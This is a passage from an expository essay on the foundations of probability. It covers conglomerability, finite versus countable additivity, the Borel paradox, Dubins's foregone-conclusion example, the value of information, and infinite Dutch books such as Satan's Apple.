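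The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the agent must have primitive conditional credences that follow Dubins's rules, even given events of probability 0. Second, enough sets must count as events to construct the partition used in the proof. Third, κ must not be weakly inaccessible. It would be weakly inaccessible if one could not reach it from smaller infinite sizes, either by moving to the next size up or by combining fewer than κ sets that are each smaller than κ. This last assumption excludes little, since the standard axioms of set theory do not prove that any weakly inaccessible size exists.

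A prior avoids all these failures if it is completely additive, which means that the union of any number of events of probability 0 also has probability 0. On the dartboard, such a prior must put all its probability on countably many points. It is conglomerable in every partition, because the countably many cells that contain those points have a total probability of 1, but it cannot be uniform. Requiring conglomerability in every partition would therefore rule out a uniform prior for the dart as well as for the lottery, which complicates the case for stopping at countable additivity.

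### Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities

An agent that has no credences conditional on events of probability 0 also avoids the failure. Arntzenius and colleagues call this "prohibitive", because Gretel would have no guidance about what to believe if she learned which line the dart hit.

Kolmogorov's theory, the standard one in mathematics, provides guidance without primitive conditional probabilities. It conditions on a whole sigma-field 𝒢, which represents a question: the agent will learn, for each event in 𝒢, whether it occurred. The conditional probability of a claim A is a function g that assigns a number to each possible outcome. It can depend only on the answer to the question, and for every event G in 𝒢 it must satisfy

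∫_G g dP = P(A and G).

If G is the whole board, this equation makes P(A) the average of g. The definition therefore requires disintegrability, and g cannot exceed P(A) in every cell. For any countably additive prior, the Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that such a g exists.

If the pairing in Gretel's cells matches equal widths inside the strip with equal areas outside it, any bundle of neighbouring cells has 0.05% of its area inside the strip and 99.95% outside, however thin the bundle is. The definition's equation therefore gives the strip probability 0.0005 in almost every cell. The remaining 0.9995 goes to the partner point, although the line contains infinitely many points. Kolmogorov's theory prevents non-conglomerability here by violating the mild assumption.

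### The Borel paradox

Under this theory, an agent's credence after learning that an event occurred can depend on which question the agent asked. Émile Borel discussed the best-known example in 1909, and Myrvold (2014) works through the numbers in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*. Someone picks a point uniformly at random from the surface of a sphere, and the agent learns that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles. How probable is it that the point is closer to the equator than to a pole?

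Half of the Greenwich circle's length is closer to the equator than to a pole, which suggests a probability of 1/2. But the region of the sphere closer to the equator has 1/√2 of the surface area, about 0.707. The probability depends on which question we asked to learn that the point is on the Greenwich circle. If we asked which meridian the point is on, the probability is 0.707, because all meridians are alike and each must therefore have the average value. If we asked which circle parallel to the Greenwich circle the point is on, the probability is 1/2, because the natural distribution on each of those circles is uniform.

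Strictly, the equation does not determine the answer for any single circle, because changing g on a set of probability 0 leaves every integral the same. We need a further condition to fix the value. Myrvold uses continuity, which requires neighbouring circles to have similar distributions.

Myrvold concludes that these functions are useful for calculation but are not, in general, probabilities conditional on an event, because such probabilities should depend only on the event, not on how one describes it. Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei (2016), in *Conditioning using conditional expectations*, call the example a pseudo-paradox. They prove that the two sigma-fields have different structures, so the conflicting answers do not come from describing the same conditioning problem in two coordinate systems. They also trace the preference for 1/2 to the sphere's geometrical symmetry, which is not part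 of its structure as a probability space.

This defence is convincing when the agent knows how it obtained its evidence. An instrument that measures longitude with a small error places the point in a thin wedge, which is widest at the equator. An instrument that measures distance from the plane of the Greenwich circle places the point in a band of nearly even width. Agents using these two instruments have different evidence at every finite level of precision, so they should have different credences. Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities* that the things an agent may condition on, such as the possible results of an experiment, always form a partition. But if the agent merely supposes that the point is on the circle, it has no reason to prefer one partition over another, and Myrvold's objection stands.

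Primitive conditional probabilities have difficulties of their own. Myrvold discusses the philosopher Cian Dorr's example of a fair coin tossed every day, with no first or last day. Let P be "heads on every past day", F "heads on every future day" and H "heads today". Shifting the dates by one day turns P into "H and P", and "H and F" into F. If the date makes no difference, the odds of P against "H and F" must equal the odds of "H and P" against F. Adding H cannot make P or F more probable, so the odds match only if it leaves both probabilities unchanged. Provided that P and F each have positive probability given "P or F", the agent must therefore be certain of heads today given heads on every past day, although the tosses are independent.

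### Learning an answer and giving it probability 0

Kolmogorov's theory can also produce improper conditional distributions. A regular conditional distribution combines the functions g for all claims so that each outcome has a countably additive probability. It is proper if an agent that learns which cell is true always gives that cell probability 1.

Myrvold describes a sigma-field on the interval from 0 to 1 that consists of every countable set and every set whose complement is countable. Each single point is an event in this field, so learning which events occurred identifies the exact point. But under the uniform prior every event in the field has probability 0 or 1, so the constant function g = P(A) satisfies Kolmogorov's equation. An agent that learns that the point is exactly 0.2 can therefore still have credence 1/2 that it is in the left half, and credence 0 that it is 0.2. Any other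 solution differs from this one only on a set of probability 0.

Easwaran proposed allowing only sigma-fields that contain every event formed by combining cells of a given partition. If the cells are single points, the field then contains the left half, and an agent that learns "0.2" becomes certain that the dart landed there. This rule does not prevent every failure. Suppose a fair coin is tossed infinitely often, and two sequences of results belong to the same cell if they differ in only finitely many places. Each cell contains countably many sequences, so it has probability 0. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, every event that combines such cells has probability 0 or 1. So the conditional distribution again equals the prior almost everywhere, and the agent gives probability 0 to the cell it has learned is true. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that some countably additive priors have no regular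 conditional distribution at all.

### Evidence in finitely many symbols

Real agents may never face these problems. Myrvold observes that an experimenter who records results in a finite alphabet, in a notebook of finite capacity, can record only finitely many different results. Even with no limit on length, there are only countably many finite strings, because they can be listed by length and then alphabetically. If an agent's evidence is always a finite string, the possible strings form a countable partition, and countable additivity guarantees conglomerability over that partition.

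Suppose Gretel learns the position of her cell's line within the strip one decimal digit at a time. After any finite number of digits, she knows only that the dart is in a certain bundle of cells. With the even pairing, her credence in the strip is still exactly 0.0005. It would rise to 1 only after she had learned infinitely many digits.

A finite string can name an exact line, such as "the line halfway across the strip". But Gretel learns that she has received this report, and there are only countably many possible reports. Under countable additivity, the reports with probability 0 have a total probability of 0. So with probability 1 she will receive a report that has positive probability, and can update by the ordinary ratio formula.

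Statisticians do seem to condition on exact values when they calculate the probability of data given, for instance, that a coin's bias is exactly 0.3. Myrvold replies that learning from the data does not require this. The new credence that the bias lies in some range is P(data and range) / P(data), and the data have positive probability. Statisticians use the exact values only to calculate the numerator and denominator.

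The sure loss also depends on treating the cells separately. A bookmaker could describe all of Gretel's called-off purchases in one sentence, but together they amount to buying a ticket on the strip for 99 cents. She values that ticket at a twentieth of a cent, so she would refuse the offer before learning which cell the dart hit.

Restricting evidence to finite strings protects a merely finitely additive agent from non-conglomerability only if the strings have a maximum length. The possible pieces of evidence then form a finite partition, and finite additivity guarantees conglomerability in any finite partition. If the strings can be arbitrarily long, they can encode any of the three-number cells in the integer lottery, so an agent with a uniform prior on the integers can still violate conglomerability.

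## An experiment whose result is known in advance to change the agent's mind

The cells of a partition can be the possible results of an experiment. If an agent that conditionalizes is non-conglomerable in such a partition, it knows before the experiment that its credence in a certain claim will change, and in which direction, whatever the result. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld named such a change a foregone conclusion in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996). Countable additivity rules out foregone conclusions for every experiment with countably many possible results. It also limits how often evidence can mislead the agent.

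### A limit on misleading evidence

Suppose a researcher wants an agent to believe a hypothesis H. The researcher reports all the data honestly but decides when to stop collecting them. The agent's credence in H starts at p, and the researcher plans to stop as soon as it reaches a higher target q. If each observation has countably many possible values, the probability of ever reaching the target is at most p/q. The proof has four steps:

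1. Let d₁, d₂, … be the possible data records at which the agent's credence first reaches q. They are mutually exclusive, because each record ends at the first such moment. Let R be the event that one of them occurs.
2. Given any record dᵢ, the agent's credence in H is at least q, so P(H and dᵢ) ≥ q × P(dᵢ).
3. Adding up over all the records gives P(H and R) ≥ q × P(R).
4. P(H and R) cannot exceed P(H), which is p. So q × P(R) ≤ p, and P(R) ≤ p/q.

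The researcher is therefore certain to reach the target only if q is no higher than p, in which case the target was already met before the experiment.

A similar argument shows how often the researcher can succeed when H is false. Given any record dᵢ, the agent's credence in not-H is at most 1 − q, so P(not-H and R) ≤ (1 − q) × P(R) ≤ (1 − q)p/q. Dividing by P(not-H) = 1 − p gives

P(R | not-H) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)].

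If H is false, the probability that the researcher ever raises the agent's credence to the target is at most the prior odds of H divided by the target odds. Suppose the agent starts with credence 0.05 and the researcher wants to raise it tenfold, to 0.5. The probability of ever succeeding is at most 1/10, and if H is false it is at most 1/19, or about 5%. By contrast, a researcher who repeats a conventional significance test at a fixed level after every observation will, with probability 1, eventually get a "significant" result even if there is no effect.

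Step 3 uses countable additivity, because there may be infinitely many records. Finite additivity gives only

P(H and R) ≥ q × [P(d₁) + P(d₂) + …],

and for a merely finitely additive prior the sum in brackets can be smaller than P(R).

### Dubins's example

Dubins found an example in which the protection fails completely. He described it to de Finetti in a personal communication, according to Howson's *Beyond finite additivity* (2024). Someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight, and a screen then displays a positive integer X. Let E be the event that the coin landed heads. If E is true, X equals n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If E is false, X is drawn from a fair lottery on the positive integers.

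The agent can work out in advance what it will believe after seeing any number n:

P(X = n and E) = 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ
P(X = n and not-E) = 1/2 × 0 = 0

So P(X = n) is positive and P(E | X = n) = 1. The agent is undecided about the coin now, but any number it sees will make it certain of heads. By the p/q bound, its credence in E should reach 1 with probability at most 1/2, and with probability 0 if the coin landed tails. Instead, its credence is certain to reach 1 whether the coin landed heads or tails. The bound fails because the probabilities of the individual numbers sum to only 1/2, although the screen is certain to display one of them.

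In a finite version of the experiment, some numbers are evidence for tails. Suppose that after tails the number comes from a fair lottery with 1,024 tickets. A number below 10 is evidence for heads, 10 is neutral, and any number from 11 to 1,024 is evidence for tails. If the coin landed tails, the screen will show one of these higher numbers about 99% of the time, so the agent will usually move towards the truth. With more tickets the neutral number is higher, and with infinitely many tickets no number is high enough to be evidence for tails.

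The gap between the agent's credence before and after looking is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which equals the weight of the purely finitely additive part of its prior. Conditional on E, the prior is countably additive. Conditional on not-E, it is purely finitely additive, like any uniform prior on the integers. Each component has weight 1/2. Schervish and colleagues proved in 1984 that the gap can't exceed the weight of the purely finitely additive part, and Dubins's example reaches this limit. If the coin lands heads only 1% of the time, the weight and the gap are both 0.99, and an agent that starts out 99% confident of tails will become certain of heads whatever number it sees.

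De Finetti knew this looks odd, but he wrote that such surprises are "called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them", because complications always arise when we pass from the finite to the infinite. Howson calls this reply disingenuous. He thinks an agent comes very close to contradicting itself if it is undecided about E while admitting that any observation will make it certain of E.

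### A flat prior on an unknown rate

Improper priors, which statisticians use routinely, can produce the same effect in a milder form. Suppose a radioactive source emits particles at an unknown rate θ per minute. A fair coin toss determines whether a detector runs for X = 1 minute or X = 2 minutes, and the agent learns only the number of particles detected, Y. Given X and θ, Y has a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for the number of independent random events in a fixed period, with mean Xθ. The agent has no idea of the rate, so it gives equal weight to all positive values of θ, independently of X.

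To find the weight of a count y when X = x, the agent integrates its Poisson probability over all rates:

∫₀^∞ e^(−xθ) (xθ)^y / y! dθ = 1/x

(Substituting u = xθ leaves 1/x times an integral that equals 1.) Every count therefore has weight 1 if the detector ran for one minute and 1/2 if it ran for two. Since the two durations were equally probable at the start, the agent's new credence in X = 2 is

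(1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3.

Every possible count, including 0, lowers the probability of X = 2 from 1/2 to 1/3, so the agent knows before it reads the detector that it will come to favour the shorter run.

If the prior is cut off at a maximum rate, the agent's expected credence after seeing the count equals its prior credence. Suppose the rate is uniform between 0 and 1 million per minute. The count is then spread almost evenly up to 1 million after one minute, and up to 2 million after two. A count below 1 million, which has probability 3/4, lowers the credence in X = 2 to about 1/3. A higher count, which has probability 1/4, raises it to almost 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which is the prior credence. As the maximum rate grows, a count must be higher to favour X = 2, and under the flat prior over all rates no count favours it.

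The result depends on which improper prior the agent uses. If the agent weights each rate by 1/θ, another common way to represent ignorance about a rate, the integral becomes 1/y for both durations, so any count above 0 leaves the agent's credence in X = 2 at 1/2.

### Paying not to look

Foregone conclusions also affect the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967, as Janina Hosiasson had in 1931, that an agent that conditionalizes should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. For an experiment with finitely many possible results Bᵢ, the expected utility of any act a is an average over those results:

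EU(a) = Σ P(Bᵢ) × EU(a | Bᵢ).

An agent that looks at the result first can choose the best act for each result, while an agent that decides now must choose a single act for all of them, so looking first gives an average at least as high. The theorem depends on the equation above, which is a form of disintegrability.

In Dubins's example, the equation fails. Suppose the agent can accept or decline a bet that pays 1 if the coin landed heads and costs 2 if it landed tails. If it decides now, accepting has expected value 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −0.5, so it declines and gets 0. If it looks at the screen first, it will become certain of heads whatever the number, and will accept. Looking first therefore amounts to accepting the bet in every case, which the agent now values at −0.5, so it would pay up to 0.5 to avoid seeing free evidence. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld drew this consequence and discussed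 whether paying in such cases could be rational.

A defender of the agent's prior can say that the agent should refuse to look, but an agent cannot always control what it learns. A bookmaker could buy a ticket on heads from the agent for 50 cents, show it the number, and sell the ticket back for $1. Once the agent sees the number, its refusal will also look like a mistake to it, because it will then be certain that the bet wins.

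Refusing to look is also strange because the agent would value a less informative screen. Suppose the screen shows only whether the number is above 10. If the number is 10 or less, the agent becomes certain of heads and accepts the bet. If the number is above 10, the agent's credence in heads falls to 1/1,025 and it declines. It therefore gains 1 with probability 1/2 × (1 − 1/1,024) and loses with probability 0, so it values the plan at about 0.4995. After seeing "above 10", the agent is almost certain of tails, but it knows that the exact number would make it certain of heads.

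A screen that distinguishes all the numbers up to 20 is slightly better still, and one that distinguishes them up to 30 is better again. The value of these screens rises towards 0.5 without reaching it. But a screen that shows every number exactly is worth −0.5, which is less than having no screen.

So the number is useful to the agent, and the harm comes from conditionalizing on it. In his reply to Dubins, which Howson describes, de Finetti proposed a family of rules, one for each k: bet on heads if the number is at most k, and on tails if it is higher. For an even-money bet, the rule with k = 10 wins with probability 1 − 1/2¹¹, or about 0.9995. An agent that conditionalizes always bets on heads and wins with probability 1/2. By the agent's own prior, any of de Finetti's rules is better than conditionalizing. But none is best, since a higher k always does slightly better, and the agent must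 be able to commit to a rule in advance. If it chose k = 10 and the screen displays 11, it has to bet on tails although its conditional credence in heads is 1.

### Expecting one's own change of mind

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984 that Dubins's agent violates. According to this principle, called Reflection, an agent's present credence in a claim, given that its future credence in the claim will be r, should be r:

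P(A | future credence in A is r) = r.

Dubins's agent has credence 1/2 in heads but is certain that this credence will be 1 after it sees the experiment's result. Conditioning on something already certain changes nothing, so the agent's credence in heads, given that its future credence will be 1, is still 1/2, whereas Reflection requires this conditional credence to be 1.

The principle needs restriction. Someone who expects to take a drug that will make them believe they can fly should not believe it now. Howson therefore applies Reflection only to future credences the agent will reach by an "epistemically sound" method. If conditionalization is such a method, the agent must already be certain of heads, which is absurd because it knows the coin is fair. One could conclude that conditionalization is not sound in this case. Howson set out this argument in 2014 but later called it "a strategy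 of despair", because conditionalization is how Bayesians learn from experience, and little of their theory would remain without it.

De Finetti's standard of coherence does not settle whether the agent must conditionalize. It treats P(E | X = n) as the price of a called-off bet that the agent makes before learning anything. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), lecture notes from a summer school on imprecise probabilities, calls this a "static constraint" and says that setting such a price "involves no change in information". An agent can therefore meet this standard even if it gives heads a conditional credence of 1 for each number and then adopts some other credence when a number appears.

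The statistician Michael Goldstein has argued for a condition that does link present and future. It uses de Finetti's term "prevision", the price at which an agent would buy or sell an uncertain quantity, which corresponds to the agent's expectation of it. Goldstein's principle of temporal coherence requires an agent's present prevision for a quantity to equal its present prevision for its own future prevision. In Dubins's example, the agent's credence in heads is 1/2, so its expected future credence must also be 1/2. But if the agent is going to conditionalize on the exact number, its expected future credence is 1. The agent therefore cannot both satisfy Goldstein's principle and expect to conditionalize on the exact number.

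*Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) applies this approach to the paradox. It recasts conditioning in geometric terms, offers a "foundational resolution", and uses it to assess the value of the paradoxical data and to treat finite approximations.

A simple calculation shows what temporal coherence can look like here. Suppose the agent plans to treat all numbers above 10 alike. It will have credence 1 in heads after any number up to 10, and 1/1,025 after any higher number. The first case has probability 1,023/2,048 and the second 1,025/2,048, so its expected future credence is

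1,023/2,048 + 1/2,048 = 1/2.

Temporal coherence therefore permits this plan, and the agent would no longer pay to avoid looking. But if the screen displays 11, the agent must almost rule out heads, even though 11 had positive probability given heads and zero probability given tails. It has to ignore part of what it has learned, and its prior gives no reason to choose 10 as the cut-off rather than 11 or 1,000.

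For a countably additive agent and an experiment with countably many results, Reflection and temporal coherence both follow from conditionalization, because the agent's present credence is an average of the credences it might come to have. Someone who accepts merely finitely additive priors has already denied that this averaging must hold, so they can deny the principles too. The remaining support is an intuition Howson takes from the philosopher Jos Uffink, that if someone is certain they will lower a probability, it must already be too high. This intuition is hard to resist when the agent has no doubts about its evidence, memory or reasoning, but in Dubins's example it suggests a prior of 1 for heads even though the coin is fair.

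Howson instead blames the fair lottery. He rules it out by requiring that if each of countably many claims has probability 1, so does their conjunction. This rule is weaker than countable additivity, and his reason for it is that deduction should preserve certainty, even from infinitely many premises. In Dubins's example, the claim "if the number is n, the coin landed heads" has probability 1 for each n, because its only exception has probability 0. The screen must display some number, so together these claims imply heads. By Howson's rule, heads then has probability 1, which contradicts the prior of 1/2. The rule also excludes the lottery even without the coin, since each ticket has probability 1 of losing but one must win.

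This rule excludes Dubins's example but not a close variant. Suppose that after tails, the screen shows a number drawn from the fair lottery with probability 0.999 and from the geometric distribution with probability 0.001. Every combination of a coin result and a number now has positive probability, so only an impossible event has probability 0, and the prior satisfies Howson's rule. But each number is 1,000 times as probable after heads as after tails, so whatever number the agent sees, its credence in heads rises from 1/2 to about 0.999. An agent that follows the rule can therefore still know in advance that it will become almost certain, though not that it will become completely certain.

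### Choosing which partitions matter

Another response is to require conglomerability only where the agent will need it. The statisticians David Heath and William Sudderth developed this idea in 1978 for problems of statistical inference. Such a problem has one partition into the possible values of the unknown parameter and another into the possible data. Their condition requires the agent's credences to average correctly over both, and places no constraint on other partitions. Statisticians can then keep some useful improper priors, such as a flat prior on the mean of a normal distribution with known variance. The condition rules out both Dubins's example and the combination of a fair coin and a flat prior on the rate of emission.

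This would be a good solution if an agent could test its experiments one by one. However, two experiments can each satisfy the condition while the combination of them violates it. Suppose again that E is the event that a hidden fair coin landed heads, and that there are two screens:

- The first screen shows an integer X, drawn from a uniform prior on all the integers, positive, negative and zero.
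- The second screen shows Y = X + G, where G is a hidden integer. After heads, G comes from a distribution that gives every integer a positive probability, such as 1/3 for 0 and 1/3 × 1/2ᵏ for each of k and −k. After tails, G comes from a uniform prior on all the integers. In both cases G is independent of X.

The agent learns nothing about the coin from seeing X alone, because X has the same distribution after heads and tails. Seeing Y alone can also leave its credence at 1/2. A uniformly random integer plus an independent offset is still uniformly random, so the agent can treat Y as equally probable after heads and tails. Each experiment therefore passes the test. But if the agent sees both numbers, it can subtract one from the other to find G. Every value of G has positive probability after heads and probability 0 after tails, so the agent becomes certain of heads whatever numbers it sees.

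The order of the screens does not matter. After the first, the agent's credence in heads is 1/2, and the agent knows that the second will raise this credence to 1. To rule out such predictable changes, an agent would have to check the combined results of all the experiments it might ever perform. A statistician analysing a single data set can perhaps do this, but an agent that must learn from whatever it encounters cannot list its experiments in advance. It also cannot require conglomerability in every countable partition, because the 1984 theorem rules that out.

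### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method now popular in machine learning, leads to merely finitely additive priors if one interprets its results as beliefs. It puts a margin of error around any model's predictions without assuming anything about how the model works or how the data are distributed. In one version, an engineer trains a model to predict temperatures and then tests it on 19 days outside the training data. If the largest error on those days is 3 degrees, the engineer reports each new prediction with a margin of 3 degrees either way.

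The method assumes that the 19 test days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The error on the new day is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It is the largest with probability 1/20 if there are no ties, so the true temperature falls within the margin with probability at least 95%.

This guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 errors that the engineer might have observed. It does not mean that an agent who has seen these particular errors should be 95% confident that the next one will be no larger than 3 degrees. To get a credence, one has to add a rule that the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1968: given any n observed values, the next is equally likely to fall in each of the n + 1 intervals they mark out on the number line. Harold Jeffreys had earlier assumed the case n = 2, in which a third measurement is equally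 likely to fall below, between or above the first two.

Hill showed that no countably additive prior follows this rule if the observations are exchangeable and all different. The argument for n = 1 is short. Give each observation a score between 0 and 1 that increases with its value, and let s be the expected score of any one observation.

1. Hill's rule says that the second observation is above the first with probability 1/2, whatever the first is. So the cases in which the first is the smaller contribute s/2 to the expected score of the smaller observation.
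2. By exchangeability, the cases in which the second is the smaller contribute another s/2. The smaller of the two observations therefore has expected score s, the same as the first observation.
3. But the smaller score is never above the first score, and half the time it is strictly below it. Under countable additivity, its expectation must then be less than s, which is a contradiction.

Finite additivity avoids the contradiction at step 3, because a quantity can be positive in every case and still have expectation 0. For example, if X comes from a fair lottery on the positive integers, 1/X is always positive, but the agent is certain that it is below 1/1,000, below 1/1,000,000, and so on, so its expectation is 0. Lane and Sudderth (1978) proved in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference* that finitely additive distributions that follow Hill's rule exist for every n.

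Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, trace conformal prediction back to this work. In the simplest case, where each prediction uses only earlier values of the same quantity, the method divides the number line into exactly the intervals of Hill's rule. They then apply a theorem they credit to Lane and Sudderth (1975). If an exchangeable, finitely additive prior follows Hill's rule at every sample size, it is non-conglomerable in some countable partition. In their outline of the proof, some event has probability below 1 beforehand but probability 1 given every cell of the partition, like heads in Dubins's example.

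The result does not affect the 95% guarantee. The result applies only if an agent turns the margins into credences by Hill's rule and keeps doing so as data accumulate, for example in a system that makes a sequence of decisions. Datta and colleagues recommend that such a system keep its beliefs in a countably additive model and use conformal prediction only as a final check on the output. They do not measure how often the failure would cause problems in practice.

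They also write that all countably additive priors are conglomerable. This is true for partitions whose cells all have positive probability, the only ones their definition considers, but not for uncountable partitions such as Gretel's. A countably additive model therefore protects the system from foregone conclusions as long as its data can take only countably many values, as any digital record does.

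## Infinitely many offers, each worth accepting

In the integer lottery, Satan ruined Gabriel with infinitely many bets, but Gabriel also had a merely finitely additive prior. We can isolate the effect of infinitely many offers by looking at cases in which the agent is certain of everything that matters. Arntzenius and colleagues describe several such cases and base their defence of Gabriel on them.

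### Satan's Apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take any of them. She eats whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In the version in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 is a quarter, and piece k is 1/2ᵏ of it. Each piece's utility equals its size, and expulsion lowers Eve's utility by 10.

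Piece k adds 1/2ᵏ to Eve's utility, whatever else she takes. One more piece never turns a finite collection into an infinite one, so it cannot affect whether she has to leave. But if she takes every piece, her utility is 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 if she takes none.

Suppose Eve must decide all at once which pieces to take. Satan argues that she should choose a collection containing piece 1, because it improves any collection, and that the same is true of every other piece. Arntzenius and colleagues explain why this sounds right by comparing it with choosing an outfit. If someone has finitely many outfits, and their green trousers go better with everything than their other trousers do, they should wear the green ones. Some outfit must be best, and it must include the green trousers, because swapping them into an outfit without them would improve it.

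This reasoning works only if there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best collection, because any infinite collection is worse than nothing and adding a piece improves any finite one. The first of the paper's two theses is therefore that, with infinitely many options, rationality does not require an agent to make every dominant choice, meaning every choice that is better whatever else the agent chooses.

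The first n pieces are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so Eve can get as close to 1 as she likes without reaching it. Ten pieces give her 0.999. Meacham suggests that in such cases an agent may choose any option whose value is within a tiny margin of the limit. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly advise taking a large number of pieces, but they note that some cases have no limit. If God lets someone choose how many years to live, and every year is worth the same, each answer is worse than any larger one by at least a full year.

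### One piece at a time

Now suppose Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series seems to serve the agent's concerns but the series as a whole does not. What Eve should do depends on how much control she has over her later choices.

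If she can bind herself, that is, commit irrevocably now to a plan of later choices, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. She is then in the same position as when she decided all at once.

If she cannot bind herself, her present choice may still influence the later ones. If she is confident that taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. This influence has to be extremely reliable. If, after refusing piece 1, she still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. The same applies to a commitment that can lapse.

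Finally, Eve may be sure that her present choice does not affect the later ones. She can then treat them as fixed, and piece k is worth taking whatever they are. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and each caring only about Eve. Advisor 37 cannot affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. This leads to their second thesis, that an agent unable to bind itself may be ruined without being irrational.

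Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree about what the advisors should do. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by what it would be evidence for. Suppose advisor 37 thinks that the other advisors will either all take their pieces or all refuse them. His piece is worth 1/2³⁷, or about 7 trillionths. If his taking it is evidence that raises the probability of the others taking theirs by even one trillionth, that increase lowers Eve's expected utility by about 9 trillionths. Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues, who accept causal decision theory, reject this reasoning because his refusal would not change what the others do.

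Eve could reason like advisor 37, since the same argument applies to every piece and her present choice may be evidence about her later ones. Meacham stipulates that it is not evidence about them, and under both theories she should then take every piece.

### Trumped and Rouble Trouble

The mistake is easier to find in two related puzzles. In Trumped, Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Each deal looks good, but if Donald always accepts, he stays in Hell forever.

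In Rouble Trouble, Donald pays a bank a million dollars for a series of offers. At 12:00 the bank gives him roubles 1 to 10 if he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. At 12:30 it gives him the next ten on the same condition, and so on at ever shorter intervals until 1:00. His pile grows by nine roubles each time, but he burns rouble n at the nth offer, so at 1:00 he has none.

Donald's mistake is to evaluate each offer as if it were the last. If he is going to accept infinitely many later offers, he will burn every rouble anyway, so the first ten are worth nothing to him. Eve doesn't make this mistake, because each piece of apple benefits her even if she takes all the others.

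### Packages of bets

Dutch book arguments treat a sure loss as a sign that an agent's judgments conflict. Arntzenius and colleagues trace this to the principle that an agent that judges each bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable. A bet is favourable if adding it increases the agent's expected gain no matter which of the other bets the agent also takes.

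The principle is easy to prove for a finite package. If the agent starts with no bets and adds them one by one, each addition is an improvement, so the complete package is better than nothing. An infinite package has no last addition, and in Satan's Apple the value drops at the limit. Since the principle fails even for deals that involve no uncertainty, Arntzenius and colleagues see no reason to believe it for infinite packages of bets. They conclude that Dutch book arguments "have no force whatsoever in infinite cases". On their view, then, an infinite Dutch book against Gabriel does not show that he is irrational.

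But the analogy between Eve and Gabriel is imperfect. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, notes that the outcome of Satan's Apple is not the sum of the outcomes of the separate choices, because the expulsion depends on the whole collection. Gabriel's total payoff is the sum of his payoffs from the separate bets. Once God has picked a planet, Gabriel's total from the first N bets approaches his total from all of them as N grows. Only his expected total jumps, because of his prior, from 1 − 1/2ᴺ dollars for the first N bets to −1 dollar for the full set.

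### When countably many bets support countable additivity

De Finetti allowed only finite sets of bets. Stern and Kadane (2013) point out in *Coherence of Countably Many Bets* that even a simple strategy, such as betting on heads until heads comes up, has no upper limit on the number of bets. They ask which infinite sets of bets an agent should have to accept, and show that the answer determines which priors avoid a sure loss.

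Suppose a bookmaker buys αᵢ tickets on each event Aᵢ at the agent's price P(Aᵢ), where a negative αᵢ means that the bookmaker sells. One possible condition is that

|α₁|P(A₁) + |α₂|P(A₂) + …

is finite and that the net gain converges to a definite amount for every outcome. The total price then does not depend on the order in which the two sides settle the bets. Stern and Kadane prove that, if the events are closed under "not" and "or", an agent is safe from a sure loss under this condition exactly when its prior is countably additive.

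One half of the proof is a countable Dutch book like the one against the integer lottery. If the agent's prices for mutually exclusive events do not add up to its price for their union, the bookmaker trades a ticket on the union against a ticket on each event.

A weaker condition requires only that the price α₁P(A₁) + α₂P(A₂) + … and the net gain both converge. This allows series whose total depends on their order, such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose terms can be rearranged to give any total. Under this condition countable additivity is not enough. The possibilities must also divide into finitely many events that the prior cannot split into parts of smaller positive probability. The condition is too demanding, because it excludes such ordinary priors as the uniform distribution on an interval and even the distribution of the number of coin tosses until the first head.

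The order-independent condition is much more reasonable. Under it, infinitely many fair bets make a fair package for a countably additive agent, but they need not for an agent with a uniform prior on the integers. For example, that agent considers it fair to give away a ticket on any given integer, but if it gives away a ticket on every integer, one of the tickets is sure to win. This is a problem for the claim that infinite Dutch books have no force, but the agent can reply that it prices the whole package at its true cost and refuses it. The Dutch book shows that the agent's prices don't add up over infinite packages, which is what violating countable additivity means. Someone who accepts the violation will want a further reason why the prices must add up.

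### Betting before and after learning the cell

Rejecting the principle about packages does not help an agent that makes only two bets, one before it learns the cell of a non-conglomerable partition and one after. In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Gretel's credence that the dart landed in a region R is 1/3 but would be 2/3 given any cell. Before she learns the cell, she can accept a bet on which she pays $3 if the dart is in R and receives $2 otherwise. Its expected value is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3, or about 33 cents. After she learns the cell, she can accept a second bet, on which she receives $2 if the dart is in R and pays $3 otherwise. By her new credences, this bet is also worth about 33 cents. If she accepts both, she loses $1 wherever the dart landed.

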